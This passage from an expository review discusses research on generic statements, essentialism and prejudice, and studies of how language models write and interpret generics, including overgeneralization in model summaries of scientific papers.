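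The philosopher Jennifer Saul objected in 2017 that other sentences may be just as harmful as generics, and Neufeld and colleagues develop this objection. If someone says that many men of a certain ethnicity are abusive, or even that a friend's friend of that ethnicity abuses his wife, the listener will wonder why the speaker mentioned ethnicity. The obvious reason is that the speaker sees a connection between ethnicity and abuse.

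Saul's example of the friend's friend need not conflict with the finding that specific statements lower expectations. Both concern a single member of a group, but they differ in what is already being discussed. In the Zarpie book, the topic is the group, so "this Zarpie" sounds like a retreat from a claim about all Zarpies. In Saul's example, the topic is a person, and the speaker mentions the group when they could have left it out. The phrase "Ana, a student in the survey" is closer to the book if the user asked about women. If the user asked about Ana's career and the assistant brought up her sex, the reply would be closer to Saul's example.

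Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025) had participants read generic, quantified or specific statements about invented groups in the first experiment of *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*. Participants then rated the groups on ten dimensions of essentialism. Generics led them to essentialize the groups more than the other statements did. This broad effect included seeing the groups as natural kinds and expecting what was true of one member to be true of others.

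This is the most direct evidence that generics have an effect that quantified statements lack. But Shapira and colleagues have published it only as a conference abstract, which doesn't report the sample sizes, effect sizes or quantifiers used. The finding also conflicts with a 2021 study by Hoicka and colleagues, which compared generics with sentences using "many" and "most" and found that neither kind increased essentialism in children or adults.

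The choice of quantifier could explain part of the conflict. Listeners who hear a generic about an invented category tend to conclude that nearly all members have the feature, as the experiments with lorches found. "Some Zarpies eat flowers" implies far fewer, whereas "most Zarpies eat flowers" comes closer to the generic. If generics have their effect by implying high prevalence, the effect should be much larger than that of "some" but only slightly larger than that of "most". The two studies also asked different questions. People in the study by Hoicka and colleagues did expect a new Zarpie to sleep in trees after hearing that Zarpies, or most Zarpies, do so. But it is easier to get people to generalize a feature they have been told about than to get them to believe that Zarpies have many other things in common.

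An experiment could separate the effect of grammar from that of prevalence by matching the percentage in a quantified sentence to the one people infer from a generic. Researchers would first have one group of participants read "Zarpies eat flowers" and estimate what percentage of Zarpies do. If the average answer was 95%, a second group would read "95% of Zarpies eat flowers", a third would read the generic, and both would answer the questions about essentialism. Any difference between the second and third groups would be due to the form of the sentence. If there was none, the generic would matter only because it leads people to overestimate how many Zarpies eat flowers.

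What an assistant's developers should do depends on which explanation is right. If the effect depends on implied prevalence, "60% of women preferred working with people" should be safer than the generic because 60% is less than readers would have assumed, but "women overwhelmingly prefer working with people" would be no improvement. If the effect depends on the form of the sentence, even a high percentage would be better than a generic. Both explanations favor percentages in the engineering survey example, so an assistant with exact figures doesn't have to wait for researchers to agree. The uncertainty matters more when the assistant has no figures and must choose between "women" and "many women".

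### Adding a structural explanation

Another option is to keep the generic and explain it. An assistant could follow "Zarpies work in poorly paid jobs" with the explanation that the law bars them from better ones, in case readers take the generic as a statement about what Zarpies are like. Adults can understand generics as describing the effects of such constraints. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo's *Structural thinking about social categories* reports three studies with 281 participants in which people saw the properties of social groups as products of the groups' circumstances. Some participants learned about the Borunians, an invented immigrant group, from generics such as "Borunians work in poorly-paid jobs" and explanations that cited restrictive government regulations.

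In their second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether a structural explanation also reduces essentialist interpretations of generics about real groups. Participants read generics about either invented groups or real ones, such as Mexican immigrants, and some also read a structural explanation. The explanation reduced essentialist interpretations for the invented groups, as expected, but slightly increased them for the real groups.

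Shapira and colleagues conclude that structural explanations may not be enough to prevent the harm that generics do. There are several possible reasons for the increase. Readers who know nothing about Borunians have no rival explanation for their low pay and may accept the one given, whereas readers who already have a view of Mexican immigrants may treat the explanation as an excuse and hold that view more firmly. Or the explanation may support the generic, because explaining a pattern implies that it exists, and readers may accept the pattern but forget the cause. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and a slight increase could also be due to chance.

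Even if the intervention's true effect on real groups is zero, its effect differed depending on whether participants already had beliefs about the group. A wording's success with invented groups such as Zarpies or Borunians therefore can't show that it will help users who ask about immigrants or women.

### Familiar groups, short exposure and lasting effects

Neufeld and colleagues cite studies by Cimpian and Markman (2011) and Cimpian and Erickson (2012) in which generics increased essentialism about familiar groups when the sentences matched what participants already believed. This suggests that generics can reinforce a stereotype, but it is weaker evidence that they can create an essentialist belief about a familiar group.

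Zhang and colleagues' model of a listener can illustrate how much difference familiarity makes. Suppose a reader's view of women is as firm as if it rested on 29 earlier generics and 19 earlier specific statements. These numbers are invented and far lower than what an adult will have heard, but they are large enough to change the model's predictions.

| New sentences | Expected coherence, unfamiliar group | Expected coherence, familiar group |
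|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 generic | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 16 generics | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 8 generic, 8 specific | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 16 specific | 0.06 | 0.45 |

A single generic moves the reader's view of the unfamiliar group by 17 points and of the familiar one by about 1 point. By this reasoning, an assistant would have most influence when it describes groups the user has rarely heard of, such as a small religious community or the people of a distant region. One answer about women or teenagers should hardly matter, and any effect would have to build up over many conversations. However, the model gives every sentence equal weight as evidence, while people may give more weight to a source they trust or to something they heard recently.

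In the picture-book studies, participants in the generic condition heard 16 generics about one group within minutes, with nothing in between. An assistant's answer would usually contain fewer, surrounded by other material, but a regular user might read thousands of answers a year. The exposure in these studies therefore doesn't resemble that from a single answer or from a year of use.

Most of the participants were also American. Zhang and colleagues recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English, and 71% of them were white. Speakers of other languages may draw different conclusions from the forms their languages provide. Neufeld and colleagues endorse a call for work in other languages and cultures.

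Some effects of the picture book have lasted for days, so participants are unlikely to have been only repeating sentences they had just heard. But this doesn't show whether any effects remain after a month. Zhang and colleagues tested people right after the video. The advantage of quantified statements could also shrink over time, because people tend to remember them as generics. Testing essentialism a week after people had read either generics or percentages would show whether the wording still made a difference.

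## Whether generics convey an inner essence or only a real category

Someone who has read 16 generics about Zarpies may expect any two Zarpies to have a lot in common. They might expect this because they think Zarpies are born alike, or because they think Zarpie parents all raise their children the same way. Researchers disagree about whether generics themselves make people believe Zarpies have an inborn nature, or only present Zarpies as a category worth generalizing about, whatever the reason.

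### Kinds without essences

Noyes and Keil argue that a generic marks its category as a kind but leaves the cause open, so listeners infer the cause from the feature mentioned. For example, "men grow beards" suggests a biological cause, and "women are underpaid" suggests a cause involving employers. They tested this idea on 739 adults in four studies, reported in *Generics Designate Kinds But Not Always Essences* (2019).

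In the first study, participants read generic or specific statements about an invented group called Vawns, then responded to four statements about whether Vawns were a kind and four about whether they had an essence. Generics had a large effect on the kind measure and a small one on the essence measure. The second study varied the features, and generics increased essentialism only when the features were biological. The third used neutral features of animals, tools and people. In all three, generics led participants to see the category as a kind without making them more essentialist about it.

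These results suggest another reading of the older Zarpie experiments. The picture books mixed biological and cultural features, and researchers combined questions about kinds and essences into one score. Generics could have raised that score only because some of the features were biological, or only by changing answers to the questions about kinds.

The fourth study examined the generics people produce rather than those they hear. Participants produced more generics about a category when they believed it was a kind, whether they thought nature or society had made it one. So the extra generics that parents used after learning about the biology and culture of Zarpies did not necessarily come from a belief in a Zarpie essence.

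Noyes and Keil then ran a preregistered study of 240 American children aged four to nine. The children heard 16 generics about people called Vawnsies. Some children heard about biological features, such as having freckles on their feet, and others heard about cultural ones, such as thinking that stones can come alive. To test whether the children saw Vawnsies as a kind, the researchers pointed out a Vawnsie with one of the features and asked, "Is that because he's a Vawnsie?" Children said yes 87% of the time, more often than for a feature they had heard about only in a specific statement.

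The children also answered switched-at-birth questions, in which an American woman raises a Vawnsie baby. They predicted that the child would grow up with the Vawnsie features 65% of the time if those features were biological and 27% of the time if they were cultural. Among six- and seven-year-olds the figures were 69% and 23%. Four- and five-year-olds didn't distinguish between the two types, but they didn't assume an essence either, since they predicted inheritance 38% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

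However, every child in this study heard generics before answering the questions about the baby, so the study shows the effect of the features but not of the wording. If the children had heard specific statements about cultural features instead, the share of essentialist answers might have been 10% rather than 27%, or it might not have changed. The study does rule out the idea that generics make children assume an essence whatever the features are.

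*Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing* (Hoicka, Saul and colleagues, 2021) tested Saul's objection that other sentences may be as harmful as generics. The first study, with 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults, compared generics with statements about "most", "many", "some" or "this". Neither the generics nor "most" and "many" led people to essentialize Zarpies, and adults generalized more after "most" and "many" than after generics. The second study, with 100 children and 112 adults, compared generics with pictures that suggested a high or low proportion. Neither the generics nor the high-proportion pictures increased essentialism, although generics led adults to generalize more than the pictures did.

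Small samples may partly explain these null results. If each person in the first study heard only one of the five wordings, and the groups were equal in size, there were 28 adults and 20 children per wording. A comparison of two groups of 28 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but it would usually miss an effect as small as the one Noyes and Keil found on their essence measure.

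Hoicka and colleagues also found that "this Zarpie" was no better than "some Zarpies" at preventing essentializing or generalizing. This need not conflict with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that specific statements lower expectations, because they compared specific statements with no statements at all. A speaker who uses either wording has avoided the generic "Zarpies", so both may lower expectations by a similar amount.

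### Which beliefs count as essentialism

Rhodes and colleagues reply that a null result on one component of essentialism leaves the others open. This is a good answer to the claim that generics have no effect on essentialism, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that generics don't by themselves convey an inner cause, because the switched-at-birth task tests that claim directly. Rhodes and colleagues even suggest that generics may promote the view of categories as natural kinds more consistently than they promote belief in a causal essence.

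That makes the two sides' positions similar, but they use "kind" differently. For Noyes and Keil, a society can create a kind, as long as the kind's members reliably have things in common. For Rhodes and colleagues, the kind strand of essentialism is the belief that a category is natural, with a boundary that people did not draw. Neufeld and colleagues list the eight statements from the first study of adults and warn that other researchers might classify them differently. The last column below classifies them by Rhodes and colleagues' definitions.

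| Statement about Vawns | Measure in the study | Strand for Rhodes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| They are all basically the same underneath | Kind | Kind |
| They have very little in common (reversed) | Kind | Kind |
| A fact about one is very likely true of others | Kind | Kind |
| Some have a property because they are Vawns | Kind | Unclear |
| Something internal or microscopic causes their looks and behavior | Essence | Inner cause |
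| People invented the category (reversed) | Essence | Kind |
| People decide where its boundary lies (reversed) | Essence | Kind |
| A Vawn can never become a non-Vawn | Essence | Kind |

Only one of the four "essence" statements is about an inner cause. The measure therefore mostly covers whether people see the category as natural, sharply bounded and permanent, and Rhodes and colleagues expect generics to strengthen those beliefs. Because the effect on this measure was small, the adult study is evidence against part of their account as well as against a simple link between generics and inner causes. Results for each statement would show which ones produced the effect.

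### Generics as clues to category structure

Rhodes and colleagues base their account on how children interpret a sentence like "boys play baseball". By the age of two and a half, children can tell that it refers to boys in general, not particular boys. They infer that "boys" is a real division among people. According to the theory, children already expect some social categories to be fundamental and look for clues about which ones. A generic is such a clue whatever it says about the category. "Girls are great at math" should therefore strengthen the idea that girls are a distinct kind of person, just as an insulting generic would.

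The account predicts that the effect of generics depends on the kind of category. Generics should not make people essentialize tools, which don't seem to have essences, and should have little effect on how people think about animals, which they essentialize anyway. The effect should be largest for social groups, because people essentialize some groups much more than others. Rhodes and colleagues also expect the effect only with simple nouns such as "boys" or "Muslims", not with descriptions such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys".

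One experiment separated the form of a generic from the information in it by having speakers disagree. Some children heard one person say that Zarpies have striped hair and another deny it. Other children heard the second person reply that this Zarpie has striped hair, which accepts the feature but rejects the generalization. Children essentialized Zarpies more after the first conversation, even though its speakers agreed on nothing about Zarpies' hair. The number of Zarpies that children thought had striped hair can't easily explain this difference. But the second conversation may also have lowered essentialism, since one speaker explicitly refused to generalize.

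Children's inferences also depend on what they think the speaker knows. In another experiment, children heard that Zarpies were good at painting and heard nothing about a second group, the Gorps. They concluded that Gorps were bad at painting, but only if the speaker knew about both groups.

The main evidence for the account comes from *The influence of linguistic form and causal explanations* (Benitez, Leshin and Rhodes, 2022). The researchers told 199 children, aged four and a half to almost eight, and 234 adults why Zarpies had their features. Everyone first practiced distinguishing things people are born with, such as the ability to smell, from things they learn, such as the alphabet. They then viewed a 16-page picture book in one of four versions, which combined generic or specific wording with a biological or cultural cause. For example, the book might say that Zarpies have striped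 hair because they are born with it, or because others teach them to paint it.

Participants then completed four tasks. Two were the usual tasks about a Zarpie baby with an adoptive mother and about how many Zarpies share a feature. In another, they chose whether to explain a feature by what a lot of Zarpies do or by what this Zarpie likes. In the remaining task, they said whether a Zarpie could have a different feature instead.

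Children essentialized Zarpies more after generics than after specific statements, whichever cause the book gave for their features. According to Rhodes and colleagues, the children saw the features as more innate and less flexible, even when the generics said that Zarpies had learned them. Among adults, both the wording and the cause affected beliefs.

In *Reproduction of The influence of linguistic form and causal explanations*, a student project that reanalyzes the data, Reagan (2024) notes that the four tasks always came in the same order and wonders whether some adults guessed what the researchers expected. Neither point easily explains the children's results, because the task order was the same for every version of the book and young children are less likely to guess a hypothesis.

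The results for children are partly compatible with those of Noyes and Keil. Benitez and colleagues measured how much generics raised essentialist answers above the level for specific wording, while Noyes and Keil measured only the level after generics, which can be low even if generics have raised it. But the studies conflict over whether causes matter to six- and seven-year-olds. One reason may be that Noyes and Keil used features that were biological or cultural in themselves, whereas Benitez and colleagues attached different causes to the same features, so a child who remembered the striped hair but forgot the painting lessons would answer as though the book had given no cause.

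Two correlations from recordings of families are consistent with the idea that the content of generics matters little to children. In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, the link between parents' generics and children's essentialism also held for generics that contradicted stereotypes. Rhodes and colleagues describe a similar result for race, in which parents who made more generic references to race had children with more racial bias, although most of the references were about structural racism.

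### What adults infer

Most users of assistants are adults, and researchers disagree less about adults than about children. Rhodes and colleagues, citing Benitez and colleagues and Noyes and Keil, accept that adults see features as innate after a series of biological generics but not after a series of social ones. Noyes and Keil's prediction about innate traits therefore holds for adults even in data from a research group that favors the other account.

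Evidence from adults also supports the prediction that generics make people see a category as a kind. Generics had a large effect on the kind measure in the first Vawn study, and they raised adults' estimates for new features in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues reported a broader effect on adults, which suggests that generics may sometimes do more than make people see a category as a kind.

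Adults who hear a generic without a cause often supply one, which tends to be something about the people themselves. Neufeld and colleagues describe this result from the Borunian experiments, in which adults usually needed a hint before they saw outside causes behind a generic. Such an explanation need not involve an essence. Someone might say that Borunians do poorly paid work because they lack ambition, without thinking that they were born lacking it. This reasoning would still be unfair to Borunians, but it would explain how adults can look for causes inside people and yet score low on a measure of essentialism.

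Neufeld and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop making claims about the generic form alone and instead separate the effects of form, content and context. They also doubt that only generics lead people to overestimate how common a feature is. The experiments with lorches found a gap between the percentage people required to accept a generic and the percentage they inferred from it, but found no such gap for "most". Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue that the gap for "most" was hidden by averaging the percentages at which people accepted the statement. A person who accepted "most" at 70% and 90% would score 80%, although 51% might have been enough.

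In one set of experiments, participants used a continuous scale to set the minimum percentage needed for a statement to be true. Statements with "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" all implied a higher percentage than that minimum, as generics did. In a later study, cooperative speakers tended to choose the sentence whose implied percentage was closest to the true one, while speakers who gained from misleading the listener took advantage of this gap. The gap may still be larger for generics than for other wordings, but an assistant that writes "women typically" can also leave readers with too high an estimate.

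For the question about women engineers, the adult evidence suggests that the rest of the answer matters a great deal, because the preference in "Women prefer working with people" could have a biological or a cultural cause. An answer that goes on to discuss prenatal hormones resembles the biological generics that made adults more essentialist, while one that goes on to discuss career advice in schools resembles the cultural generics that did not.

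When an answer gives no cause, readers may fall back on what they already think. Noyes and Keil say gender may be a special case, because children across cultures assume it is natural but don't assume this about new social groups. They cite a study in which children thought both physical features and behavior such as liking to sew were essential to gender, while adults thought only the physical features were. Adult users may therefore be less likely than children to read a preference for working with people as inborn.

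### Essentialism, prejudice and sympathy

Essentialism isn't always harmful. Gelman notes that it leads people to look for hidden structure behind misleading appearances, which is part of the scientific impulse. But it also leads them to treat categories such as "woman" and "Black" as strong evidence of what an individual can do, and among adults it predicts stereotyping and prejudice.

*When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* examined how Black people thought about white people. Believing that biology determines a group's behavior predicted prejudice, but believing that it determines a group's physical features did not. This suggests that an assistant that explains differences in ambition by biology is more of a concern than one that explains differences in bone density that way.

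However, Bailey and Knobe (2023), whom Neufeld and colleagues cite, found that biological essentialism correlates with intergroup bias but questioned whether it causes the bias. People who already dislike a group may find it convenient to believe that its members were born that way, or a third factor, such as upbringing, could produce both the belief and the bias. Rhodes and colleagues refer to experiments in which generics about a new group immediately affected social behavior and evaluations. But those experiments varied the wording rather than participants' beliefs, so the effects could have occurred without any belief in an essence.

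Even if essentialism causes prejudice, an assistant's wording could have only a small effect on prejudice through essentialism. Suppose generics raise essentialism by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of essentialism raises prejudice by 0.2 standard deviations. The wording would then raise prejudice by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations. These figures are invented, but the product will be smaller than either effect whenever both are below one. An experiment large enough to detect a change in essentialism may therefore be much too small to detect the resulting change in prejudice.

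For some groups, essentialism goes with less prejudice. Rhodes and colleagues mention greater empathy toward LGBTQ people. Peretz-Lange (2021), in *Why does social essentialism sometimes promote, and other times mitigate, prejudice development?*, reports that essentialism promotes children's prejudices about race, ethnicity and gender but reduces those about sexual orientation, weight and illness. She suggests that part of the reason may be causal discounting, which means giving less weight to one cause after accepting another. A person who thinks body weight is inborn has less reason to blame it on laziness, whereas a person who thinks a racial gap in income is inborn has less reason to look for discrimination. The same rise in essentialism could therefore help one group and harm another.

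Generics may also affect how people treat individuals without any change in essentialism. Rothermund and Deutsch cite research by Hammond and Cimpian, which found that whether people expected a particular lawyer to be greedy depended more closely on their agreement with "lawyers are greedy" than on their estimate of how many lawyers are. This too is a correlation, but people can form such expectations without thinking that greed is inborn. An employer who accepts that "women prefer working with people" might pass over a woman for a job designing machines even if he believes that her school gave her the preference he assumes she has.

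## How often language models write generics

Researchers have tested whether models write more generics than people do in school essays and in summaries of scientific papers. Neither is much like a conversation about women or teenagers, but both have human-written examples to compare with the models' output.

### A genericity score for whole texts

*Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measures the amount of generic language in a text with one number, the genericity score. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into types, gives every clause one of 17 labels, each with a weight. The label depends on whether the clause is about a category or about particular things, and whether its verb describes a state, a habit or an event.

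| Weight | Kind of clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a category, with a lasting state or regular activity | "Students go out on Thursdays" |
| 0.5 | About a category, but with an event or a verb form that weakens the generalization | "Parks have bloomed" |
| 0 | About particular things, or a question or command | "Let kids have fun" |

The score is the weighted share of clauses. If p is the share of clauses with a given label and w is the label's weight, then:

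S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₇p₁₇

If six of an essay's ten clauses are fully generic, two are partly generic and two are not generic, the essay scores 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.7.

The original data are 61,600 essays, a quarter written by American students in grades 6 to 12 and the rest by three older models, including ChatGPT 3.5. Fomsgaard and colleagues added essays by newer models, which brought the total to 215,600. The students' scores peaked between 0.5 and 0.6, and the models' scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Newer models such as ChatGPT 5.2 were, if anything, further from the students than the older ones. Apertus, a model with public training data, was an exception, with scores closer to the students'.

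The averages are closer together than the peaks. On 500 of the essay questions, students averaged 0.56 and ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.68, a difference of about six fully generic clauses in a 50-clause essay. Scores also vary between essays, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the whole set, so many student essays scored higher than many model essays.

Teenagers may write less generically than adults because they have less general knowledge. To check this, Fomsgaard and colleagues scored 2,235 essays from the online magazine Aeon, whose writers are mostly experts. These scores also peaked between 0.5 and 0.6, and averaged 0.47, so the students' age is unlikely to explain their low scores. But no model wrote essays on the Aeon topics, so these scores can't show how models compare with experts on the same subject.

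The comparison with students is also flawed. The dataset's creators had ChatGPT infer a question that each student essay could be answering, then asked the models to answer it at a set length and "with a clear opinion". Some of the students had written from source texts, which gave them particular facts to cite. One of them reported that Paris had 147 micrograms of pollution per cubic meter, a clause with a weight of 0. The models did not receive these texts, so part of the gap may come from the task. A fairer test would give the models the same sources.

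### What the score counts

The classifier was trained on news articles and Reddit posts, and Fomsgaard and colleagues did not check its labels on the essays. They asked six people to rate some of the texts, and the ratings agreed moderately with the scores (Kendall's tau of 0.41). If there are no ties, this means that the ratings and the scores ranked about 70% of all pairs of texts in the same order. Agreement was higher for the most generic texts, with an 80% overlap between the raters' top 20 and the top 20 by score.

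However, the raters answered a broader question than the one the classifier was built for. They judged whether a text was specific, meaning concrete and tied to a particular situation, or generic, meaning that it was abstract and "could apply to many situations or people". Their agreement is good evidence that high-scoring essays are abstract, but weaker evidence that they contain many generics in the linguist's sense.

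The score also doesn't distinguish generic statements from quantified ones. "Many schools throughout the world offer distance learning" gets the full weight of 1, although it is quantified. If a model rewrote every "women" as "many women", its score might not change. Some labels are also odd. The clause "Educators continually strive to identify unique and meaningful ways" of improving results looks like a generic about educators, but it gets a weight of 0.

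The essays' subject matter is a more serious limitation for the question of essentialism. They cover topics such as phones, car culture and the Electoral College. One ChatGPT essay states that "community service requires conventional skills", which is a generic, but not about a social group, and no reader will essentialize community service. A high score on such topics doesn't show how a model describes groups of people.

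### Generics that support other generics

Fomsgaard and colleagues also used software to label how neighboring pieces of text in each essay were related, such as by cause, contrast or elaboration, where one piece adds detail to another. Elaboration normally makes a text more specific. Students used it to add a place or a personal experience. ChatGPT 3.5 tended to elaborate on a generic with another generic. For example, it followed a sentence about the skills community service requires with one about the opportunities those skills offer.

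This could matter for essentialism if specific statements offset generic ones, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' model of a listener. An answer that supports its generics only with more generics would then contain nothing to offset them.

Elaboration made up 36% of the relations in ChatGPT 3.5's essays and 22% of those in the students'. Fomsgaard and colleagues suggest that this makes highly generic essays look informative rather than argumentative, which may lower readers' resistance to them, but they did not test this on readers. The Aeon essays had 31%, about the same as ChatGPT 4o's, so these models may simply write more like adult essayists than like teenagers. The pattern is also weaker in ChatGPT 5.2, which more often places generic clauses side by side with no clear link between them.

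### Summaries of scientific findings

Summaries allow a tighter comparison than essays because a summary can be checked against the original text. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

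Two researchers classified the conclusion of each text as generalized or restricted. They counted it as generalized if it did at least one of the following:

- It stated a result as a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense, as when a treatment that "was associated" with less cancer became one that "is associated" with it.
- It recommended an action, as when a result that supported the Mediterranean diet became advice that doctors should consider it.

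A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two. The researchers compared the models' texts with the originals, so they did not count overgeneralizations that a model had copied from the original.

The table gives the percentage of texts with a generalized conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts, the set on which the researchers tested the most models. For the last column, they also told the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

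| Source | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Newer models tended to do worse, with the percentage generally rising from one version to the next within each company's range. ChatGPT-4.5 was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee report that no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarizing science. But Claude 3.7's percentage was twice that of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064), so that model may well have overgeneralized too. The newest models in the study date from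 early 2025, and several generations have replaced them since. The upward trend is a reason to test current assistants, but it doesn't show how they perform.

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26), though the interval is wide and the odds fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference. The researchers tried only one wording of the accuracy request, and it didn't mention scope, tense or sample. A request that named those features might work better.

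#### Models against expert summarizers

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the 100 full articles with human summaries of them from NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize research for other doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were much more likely than the human summaries to contain generalized conclusions (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

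An odds ratio of almost five can mean that generalized conclusions were less than twice as common in the models' summaries as in the human ones. If 40% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, the odds would be 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, which correspond to 76%. That is still a large effect, since most of the models' summaries would then have one, compared with a minority of the human summaries.

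The human writers were also a high standard for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices have more reason to exaggerate than these writers. Someone who asks an assistant about a new study might otherwise have read a press release or newspaper article, and the models might compare better with those.

#### How much of this is due to generics

A summary could count as generalized because of its tense alone, so these percentages are not rates of generics. Peters and Chin-Yee counted generics separately for the older models. In summaries of the 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 cases where the abstract had none, and removed one in 17. LLaMA 2 introduced 53 and removed 20, and Claude 2 introduced 13 and removed 12. The models most often broadened a finding by turning a quantified or otherwise limited claim into a generic.

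Generic summaries can leave out considerable detail. One trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index.

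Most of these generics are about treatments, but models could generalize findings about people in the same way. If a model summarized the engineering survey the way LLaMA 3.3 summarized the drug trial, it would write that women prefer working with people.

### Choosing between a generic and something narrower

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), compared how people and models judge such sentences. The 432 human participants were 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each took the same survey 50 times.

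The survey contained 18 findings from recent papers. Each participant saw six of them as generics ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge that weakened the claim ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated each finding on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it or use it.

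Generics seemed broader than the other forms. Putting a finding in the past tense lowered its breadth rating by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. Past-tense findings were slightly more credible than generics, by 0.05 points, while hedged findings were less credible by 0.14. These figures combine all the participants, including the models.

A credibility advantage of a twentieth of a point is tiny, and it may not hold for ordinary readers, since the past tense raised ratings more among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople. Still, the result suggests that writers lose little credibility by using the past tense. If an assistant reported that women in a survey preferred working with people, readers would probably find this about as believable as the generic "women prefer working with people" but apply it less widely.

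The models rated generic findings as broader and more credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5's ratings were 0.25 points higher for breadth and 1.05 points higher for credibility, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 and 0.69 points higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generics as narrower and less credible than laypeople did. Laypeople's breadth ratings also fell more than the models' when a generic was changed to a past-tense statement.

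At the end, participants chose the best way to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. The options, with each group's choices where Peters and colleagues report them, were:

| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | |
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | | 56% |
| "XYZ was an effective treatment" | 16% | | |

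Many people found the fourth option, "XYZ might be an effective treatment", too vague to be worth saying. Many also called the bare generic overconfident. ChatGPT-5 generated a defense of the generic as "confident" and easiest for non-experts to understand and use.

DeepSeek's answers show that not all models prefer the bare generic, and that stated preferences don't reliably predict how a model writes. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose the cautious wording in this survey, yet DeepSeek was among the models that overgeneralized in the summaries Peters and Chin-Yee collected in 2025. The two studies used different versions, which could explain the difference, but a model could also pick the careful sentence when given four options side by side and write the broad one when nothing draws attention to the choice.

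### How models interpret generics

A model that took "ravens are black" to mean "all ravens are black" might pass that reading on to users. For example, it could tell a user that girls are good at languages and then respond as if the user's daughter must be. Several studies have tested how models interpret generics, mostly with sentences about animals.

People also sometimes confuse generics with universal statements. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, cite a 2011 study in which adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. They accepted it almost 20% of the time even when they had just agreed that male ducks don't lay eggs.

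Allaway and colleagues tested four older models for the same error. They gave each model a blank followed by a generic, such as "birds can fly", and asked for the five best quantifiers to fill the blank. They used more than 10,000 generics about animals and counted how often the models suggested "all" or "every". The models made the error on under 10% to over 90% of the generics, depending on the model and the test. Mentioning an exception, such as penguins, made GPT-4 less likely to suggest "all" or "every", but made GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2 more likely to do so.

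This test is lenient, since a model that listed "most" first and "all" fifth would still count as making the error. GPT-4 also found better ways to limit a sentence, such as "only female" and "only fertile", the kind of wording that survey summaries often need.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tests whether models can reason from generics while allowing for exceptions, which philosophers call default reasoning. For example, it is reasonable to conclude from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, but not after learning that Tweety is a penguin. The researchers tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning and scored their answers on the 15 least controversial patterns. Claude 3 Opus did best, with about 96% correct. Several models did no better than guessing, and a few did much worse.

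The researchers then changed the question. They asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively, meaning with certainty, from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It doesn't, because Chuck could be an exception, but it would follow from "all cats are cute". For the simplest pattern, the averages over the 28 models were:

| Premise | Question | Correct answer | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
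| Cats are cute | Is it reasonable to infer? | Yes | 81% |
| Cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | No | 25% |
| All cats are cute | Does it follow deductively? | Yes | 75% |

The models were wrong about the generic as often as they were right about "all cats". Kirkpatrick and Sterken raise the possibility that the models treated the generic as a universal claim, and note that they may instead have overlooked what "deductively" requires or leaned towards answering yes. Strong models also scored 11 percentage points lower on average when they had to reason step by step before answering. One mistake in that reasoning was treating an exception as a refutation of the generic.

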